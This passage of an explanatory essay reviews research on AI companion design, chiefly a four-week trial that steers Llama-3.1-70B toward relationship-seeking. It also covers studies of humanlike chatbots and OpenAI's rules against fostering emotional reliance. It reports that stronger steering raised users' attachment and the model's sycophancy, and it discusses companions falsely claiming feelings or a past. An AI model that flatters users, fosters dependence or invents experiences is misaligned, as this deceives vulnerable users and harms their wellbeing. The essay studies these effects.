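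They controlled its strength with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* stands for the original activations, *v* for the steering vector and *λ* for its strength. At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive *λ* makes it warmer and more sociable, and a negative one makes it colder and more formal.

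To find *v*, the researchers used thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship (*r*<sub>T</sub>) and one that avoided it (*r*<sub>O</sub>). For each pair, training depended on a score like this:

*s* = log[*π*(*r*<sub>T</sub> | *h* + *v*) / *π*(*r*<sub>T</sub> | *h*)] − log[*π*(*r*<sub>O</sub> | *h* + *v*) / *π*(*r*<sub>O</sub> | *h*)]

*π* is the probability that the model produces a reply. The score is positive if adding *v* raises the probability of the warm reply relative to the distant one. Training adjusted *v* to increase the score. It also ran in reverse, so that subtracting *v* favours the distant reply.

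The researchers steered the model rather than telling it how friendly to be, because users can undo such instructions. In simulated conversations, a user asked the model to change its manner, for instance to "act more like a tool". Models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A calibration study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose, with little loss of coherence.

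In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the steered model, Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a steering strength (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a topic (personal matters or British policy), and a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered further questions.

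The table compares the two positive strengths with the two negative ones in the four-week trial.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 0 to 100 | +7.4 |
| Likeable | 0 to 100 | +5.4 |
| Helpful | 0 to 100 | +0.2, not significant |
| Feeling understood and connected | 0 to 100 | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 0 to 100 | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 0 to 100 | +5.8 |
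| Emotional health | Standard deviations | 0.00, not significant |
| Social health | Standard deviations | +0.04, not significant |

People found the relationship-seeking models more appealing, but much of that advantage wore off. These models were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Their engagement score fell by 0.17 points per session while the distant models' score rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the distant models more engaging. A company that tested only first conversations would have overestimated the advantage that remained by the twentieth session nearly threefold.

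Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster at higher strengths. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the ordinary sadness of finishing something. But participants felt less understood over the same month, which is the opposite of what people would hope for in a deepening friendship.

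At the end, the researchers also let people say goodbye to the model, which took extra time, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. People weren't randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The strongest warning is that about 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, one extra person fell into this group, or roughly four in a hundred. When the relationship-seeking model also discussed personal matters, there was one extra person for every 11. This pattern comes from trends in individuals' ratings and isn't a diagnosis of addiction, but designers who need a measure of harm could reasonably use it.

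Any average effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health over four weeks was probably tiny, given the narrow 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People's mood after a conversation was 2.5 points better with the warmer models, but this advantage also shrank. Some users may still find a pleasant ten-minute conversation worthwhile.

The subject of conversation mattered too. After a month, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. Compared with the single-session group, the policy group had improved and the personal group hadn't changed, which suggests a missed benefit more than harm. Personal conversations also raised reliance on the model by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for relationship-seeking. Designers can make a companion less warm, but they can't reasonably expect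 lonely users to avoid personal subjects.

### The best-liked strength

Users liked a strength of 0.5 best of the five. It also produced the most attachment, the strongest impression that the model was a friend and the most demand for future AI companionship. A company that adjusted its model to users' ratings would therefore choose the strength that made them most attached, with no sign that it was good for their health. If *B* is wellbeing and *H* is attachment, *B* barely changes across the strengths and *H* is highest at 0.5, so even a loose limit on *H* could rule out the most popular setting.

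Lowering the strength from *λ* = 0.5 is safer than raising it. Attachment was also lower at the maximum strength, but people liked that model less, and belief that AI really is conscious rose steadily with strength. The model's score on tests of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them, also rose from 36.9% at *λ* = −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5.

In Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can train and test separately. That is compatible with the trial, because Kirk and colleagues hadn't trained their vector to separate warmth from sycophancy. Some of the attachment they measured may therefore have been a response to flattery.

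More broadly, the trial is a limited guide to design because the vector changes jokes, declarations of feeling and invented experiences together. The results therefore can't show which of them people disliked at full strength or grew attached to at half strength. An ideal experiment would vary each one separately.

Ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the best-liked setting. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model corresponded to a strength of 0.28 (interval 0.22 to 0.39). Relationship-seeking had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The estimate relies on single replies, and the trend may have changed since. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI added guardrails to GPT-5.2 that discourage the kind of social relationship people formed with GPT-4o, a model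 from 2024.

### Why the curve settles neither theory

Kirk and colleagues compare people's dislike of models at full strength to the uncanny valley. They suggest that lavish emotion and claims of lived experience put people off when they exceed what people expect of a machine. That is a sensible guess, but the shape of their curves doesn't confirm Mori's hypothesis. Mori's curve rises at the end, whereas the fitted curves for how likeable and engaging the models were have a negative cubic term and fall at the end.

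The horizontal axis is different as well. A model at full strength acts extremely eager to be friends, which doesn't make it almost human in the way a good android is. A calmer model might resemble a real person more. Nobody in the trial rated how eerie the model was.

The trial doesn't support optimal distinctiveness either, because it measured neither of the needs in Brewer's theory. People may prefer a moderately friendly model simply because coldness is unpleasant and gushing is tiring. A proper test would arouse some participants' need for inclusion, then see whether they preferred a different level of friendliness from the other participants.

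### What users notice

A designer who varies one dimension at a time has to decide which to vary first. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. They then asked participants to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not.

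| Aspect | Share of people who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Flow of the conversation | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's point of view | 24.4% |
| Speed of replies | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness, morality, warmth or a soul | Under 0.5% each |

Hardly anyone brought up consciousness themselves, but 75% rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious when answering a questionnaire about it. Questionnaires may suggest the idea to people. The low figure for warmth is also specific to the setting, because a chatbot has little opportunity to comfort people in a chat about cooking.

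The second experiment, with 2,400 people in six of the ten countries, varied two groups of features, presentation and sociability. The more human-like presentation had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and replies that varied in speed and length, while the machine-like one had a robot emoji and quick, neutral, consistent replies. The more sociable chatbot was empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions, while the less sociable one was factual and kept to the task. Combining these features gave four chatbots, and all participants knew they were talking to a machine.

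Human-like presentation raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and sociability raised them by 0.18. Together they raised ratings by 0.39, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. In the tests by Seeger and colleagues, by contrast, cues changed one another's effects.

The more human-like chatbots didn't gain more trust. In a game with real stakes, people entrusted almost the same number of points to the most and least human-like versions. They wrote more to the most human-like one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but that chatbot also wrote more to them. This is mildly reassuring for designers who worry that a friendly manner makes people too trusting, though a short chat about food is a fairly weak test of that.

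The averages across the six countries hid some differences. In Brazil, human-like design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, trust it and see it as a friend. In Japan, the chatbot with human-like presentation but a factual manner did worse than the plain one on all three measures. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity. The result also fits the idea that people dislike mismatched features, since that chatbot looked more sociable than it was. Neither explanation deserves much confidence, because only about 100 people per country used each version and the study had no prior prediction about Japan. Still, the differences are a reason to repeat a calibration in each country where a company sells its companion.

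### When human-like claims backfire

Adding a human quality to a chatbot's words can make it seem less human. In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 short conversations between a simulated user and a chatbot. In each, the chatbot was instructed to behave in one of 16 ways, which included claiming emotions, talking of a body, expressing understanding and, for comparison, doing nothing special. A group of 628 Americans rated the chatbots in these transcripts, and then 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria did the same.

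In the larger study, companionship behaviours as a whole lowered ratings of likeability, human-likeness and trust. Claims of a relationship had the clearest effect. One chatbot answered a factual question with "Well, my darling", and another mentioned a conversation with its sister. Both kinds of claim lowered all three ratings in that study. A person who called a stranger "my darling" while explaining critical thinking would also seem odd, so raters may have been judging the chatbots as they would judge people.

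The overall effects were very small, and participants read conversations instead of having them. An endearment that looks absurd in a transcript may be welcome to someone who has used the same app for a year. The simulated chatbots also used their assigned behaviour whether or not it suited the moment. Even so, Anthis and colleagues give designers a reason to measure how human a companion seems, instead of assuming that each human-like feature makes it seem more human.

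Their results might also partly explain the findings of the trial with five strengths, because at full strength the steered model may have made more of the claims that these raters disliked. A researcher could test this by removing invented experiences and declarations of love from the strongest setting while keeping the friendliness.

### Five design positions

The most ambitious position is full emulation. Hiroshi Ishiguro has built androids in the likeness of particular people, including himself, partly to learn what makes people seem human. If companions were this human-like, users wouldn't have to learn a new way of relating to them. Full emulation is a reasonable aim for research, where visitors know what they are meeting. But a companion that fully achieved it would pass as human, which raises all the objections to deception, and a company would have to get through every imperfect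 version first. Participants in the trial also disliked the strongest setting, which suggests that more human warmth doesn't always make better company.

Mori advised stopping at the first peak, with a moderate likeness that nobody could mistake for human. The popularity of the moderate strength seems to support him, but he was describing bodies and hands, and text has no obvious first peak. His advice was also meant to avoid revulsion, and following it would not prevent people from liking a companion too much.

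A companion can be warm and sympathetic without pretending to be human. Joanne Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, described a similar aim in a post on her personal blog, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* summarises the aim as models that feel kind but not sentient, and objects that many people already treat ChatGPT as a person. The objection has some force, since participants in the British trial became attached even though they knew they were talking to AI. A designer who wants to prevent dependence therefore needs a separate limit on it.

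Advocates of deliberate distance would make machines impossible to confuse with people. A chatbot might talk like a fussy old-fashioned butler, or speak in an audibly robotic voice, as Schneier and Raghavan proposed. Animation studios similarly draw stylised characters even though they could make realistic ones. Advocates hope that people will then keep separate habits for machines and for one another. Otherwise, someone used to a companion that never disagrees may lose patience with friends who do. A clear difference would also help people judge calmly whether an AI has feelings or deserves rights.

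This position is stronger if distance means a style, like that of a kind butler, rather than coldness. People came to like the coldest model in the trial more over time, but 15.8% of those who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths. The case for distance largely depends on whether a warm but plainly artificial manner leads to less attachment than a warm and natural one, and nobody seems to have tested that.

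The remaining position is to let users choose. *The Adaptation Paradox* offers some support for this. In its experiment, 162 Americans talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some saw no avatar, some picked one of seven cartoon animals, and some described an avatar for an image generator to draw, such as a wise old owl with reading glasses. People who made their own avatar felt more rapport than people who picked one (3.96 against 3.53 out of five). However, neither group differed significantly from those who saw no avatar, so making an avatar may only avoid a loss of rapport that comes from picking one.

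In the same experiment, people rated chatbots that covertly imitated their writing style as less adaptive than chatbots that didn't change (3.74 against 4.14), so hidden adjustments may not replace visible choices. But participants chose the chatbot's appearance (an owl in glasses, for example) rather than how human-like it was, so the results may not apply to choices such as whether a companion claims to have feelings.

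Letting users choose how warm a companion is risks increasing their attachment to it. Users can already set ChatGPT's style and tone, including its warmth. If they choose what they enjoy most, many will choose a level of relationship-seeking close to the one that produced the most attachment. Using a relationship-seeking model for a month also made people want more AI companionship, so their choice depends partly on what the company gave them first.

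GPT-4o shows how strong such preferences can be. Fortune estimated that about 100,000 people were still using it every day shortly before OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made them feel it. These users' wishes deserve weight, and a company that offers such a companion owes them some care when withdrawing it. But a preference formed by using a product is weak evidence that the product is good for its user. A sensible compromise would let users choose how human-like their companion is, within limits that someone else sets.

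### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's rules work somewhat like this compromise. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool". The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority (OpenAI, 2025). Users can override style guidelines just by making clear that they want something different, as when someone asks for a realistic pirate and the model swears. Neither users nor the companies that build products on the models can override rules at the highest level, called root.

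The same version added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if someone sees the assistant as a kind of companion. A user can therefore ask for a warmer tone, but neither she nor a companion app built on the model is supposed to be able to switch off the concern for her other relationships. The rule sets no numerical limit, so OpenAI's staff still have to judge how much reliance is too much.

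OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the Spec is partly a target and that its models don't yet follow it perfectly. Jang, in her earlier post, expected people to form real emotional connections with ChatGPT and acknowledged that unintended effects of design decisions partly shaped its behaviour. According to Axios, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users, a small share of a very large number of people, sent messages in a given week that might show heightened attachment.

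Teenagers get stricter limits. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play. It clarified its guidance on relationships with teenagers in August 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version for them, which ChatGPT uses automatically if it estimates that someone is under 18. The limit therefore depends on the person as well as the feature, as it should, but age estimates will inevitably be wrong for some adults and some children.

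### The dispute over limits

Better measurement won't settle where the limit belongs. In November 2025 a workshop at Stanford, which Anthropic helped to organise, brought together researchers, campaigners and staff from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Linthicum reports that participants broadly supported companions that help people practise human connection and don't replace it. But they disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, how far companies should restrict erotic role-play for adults, and when protecting adults becomes paternalistic.

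These disagreements are more about *L* in the formula than about *B* or *H*. Two people could accept every number in the British trial and still disagree about whether one extra case of unhealthy wanting for every 23 users is tolerable. One might compare that risk to the risks adults accept from alcohol, while the other might point out that a companion's maker profits from the attachment and can change the product overnight.

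Treating a companion as practice for human relationships at least gives designers an outcome to measure. They would check whether users see more of their friends after a month or find it easier to start a difficult conversation. Users could enjoy a companion that does neither.

### The three designs, one dimension at a time

The woman whose manager humiliated her could talk to a companion that passes as human, one that is openly artificial, or a plain tool. The designer can also combine features from these options.

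There is little reason to use a photograph of a person, as the passing design does. Human-like presentation made a chatbot seem slightly more human but did not make people trust it more, and people who saw no avatar felt about as much rapport as those who saw one. A drawn character, perhaps one the user makes herself, is a reasonable starting point. If the companion speaks, its voice should suit the character.

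In conversation, the plain tool is probably too cold, at least at first. People notice and like a conversation that flows and a partner that understands their point of view, and the openly artificial design's sympathy and follow-up questions come closer to this. The designer should begin with less warmth than users like best and increase it only if their lives improve, not just their ratings of the companion. She should also test separately for flattery. A warm companion should still be able to tell the woman if she was partly to blame for what happened in the meeting.

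The evidence favours an openly artificial companion that doesn't claim an inner life or a past, though less decisively than the ethical argument does. Readers gave lower ratings to chatbots that mentioned relatives, but the effects that Anthis and colleagues single out don't include claims of emotion or a personal history. A companion that says "a boss once did the same to me" might comfort a user, but the claim would be false. A month with a relationship-seeking model also made people more inclined to believe that AI can feel.

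Most people in the trial still saw the model as more of a tool than a friend, but relationship-seeking behaviour moved their ratings 14.5 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale. This was one of its largest effects, and it appeared within a week. Designers therefore influence a companion's social role through how it behaves, whatever the marketing calls it. A companion that helps the woman prepare for a talk with her manager, or asks whether a colleague saw what happened, comforts her without making itself her only source of comfort.

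When the woman asks "Are you human?", the companion should answer truthfully. She may find the answer slightly unwelcome, since American raters liked chatbots that mentioned being an AI a little less. The designer can adjust how gently the companion says no and how quickly it returns to talking about the woman's day.

A new experiment would be most useful on companions' claims to have feelings, because existing trials test those claims together with other behaviour. Researchers could use the openly artificial design throughout, tell participants beforehand that the companion may say untrue things about itself, and compare four versions of its replies that differ in only one sentence. Each version would begin, "That sounds humiliating."

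| Step | Added sentence | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | "I'm sorry that happened." | Little, since people say this out of politeness |
| 2 | "It makes me sad to hear it." | A feeling |
| 3 | "It makes me sad, because a boss did that to me once." | A feeling and a past |

The researchers would measure loneliness, contact with friends and separation distress every week for at least a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, they would need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 400 people per group, about as many as Kirk and colleagues had at each strength. Because a difference of 0.1 would take 1,600, a small study that found no effect would offer little reassurance.

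They should also recruit enough lonely people to analyse them separately. The British trial represented the general population, most of whom hadn't used AI for company in the previous year. If step 2 comforted the average participant but left lonely ones more distressed each Friday, the designer would have to base the limit on the lonely participants, because they are the most likely to use her product.
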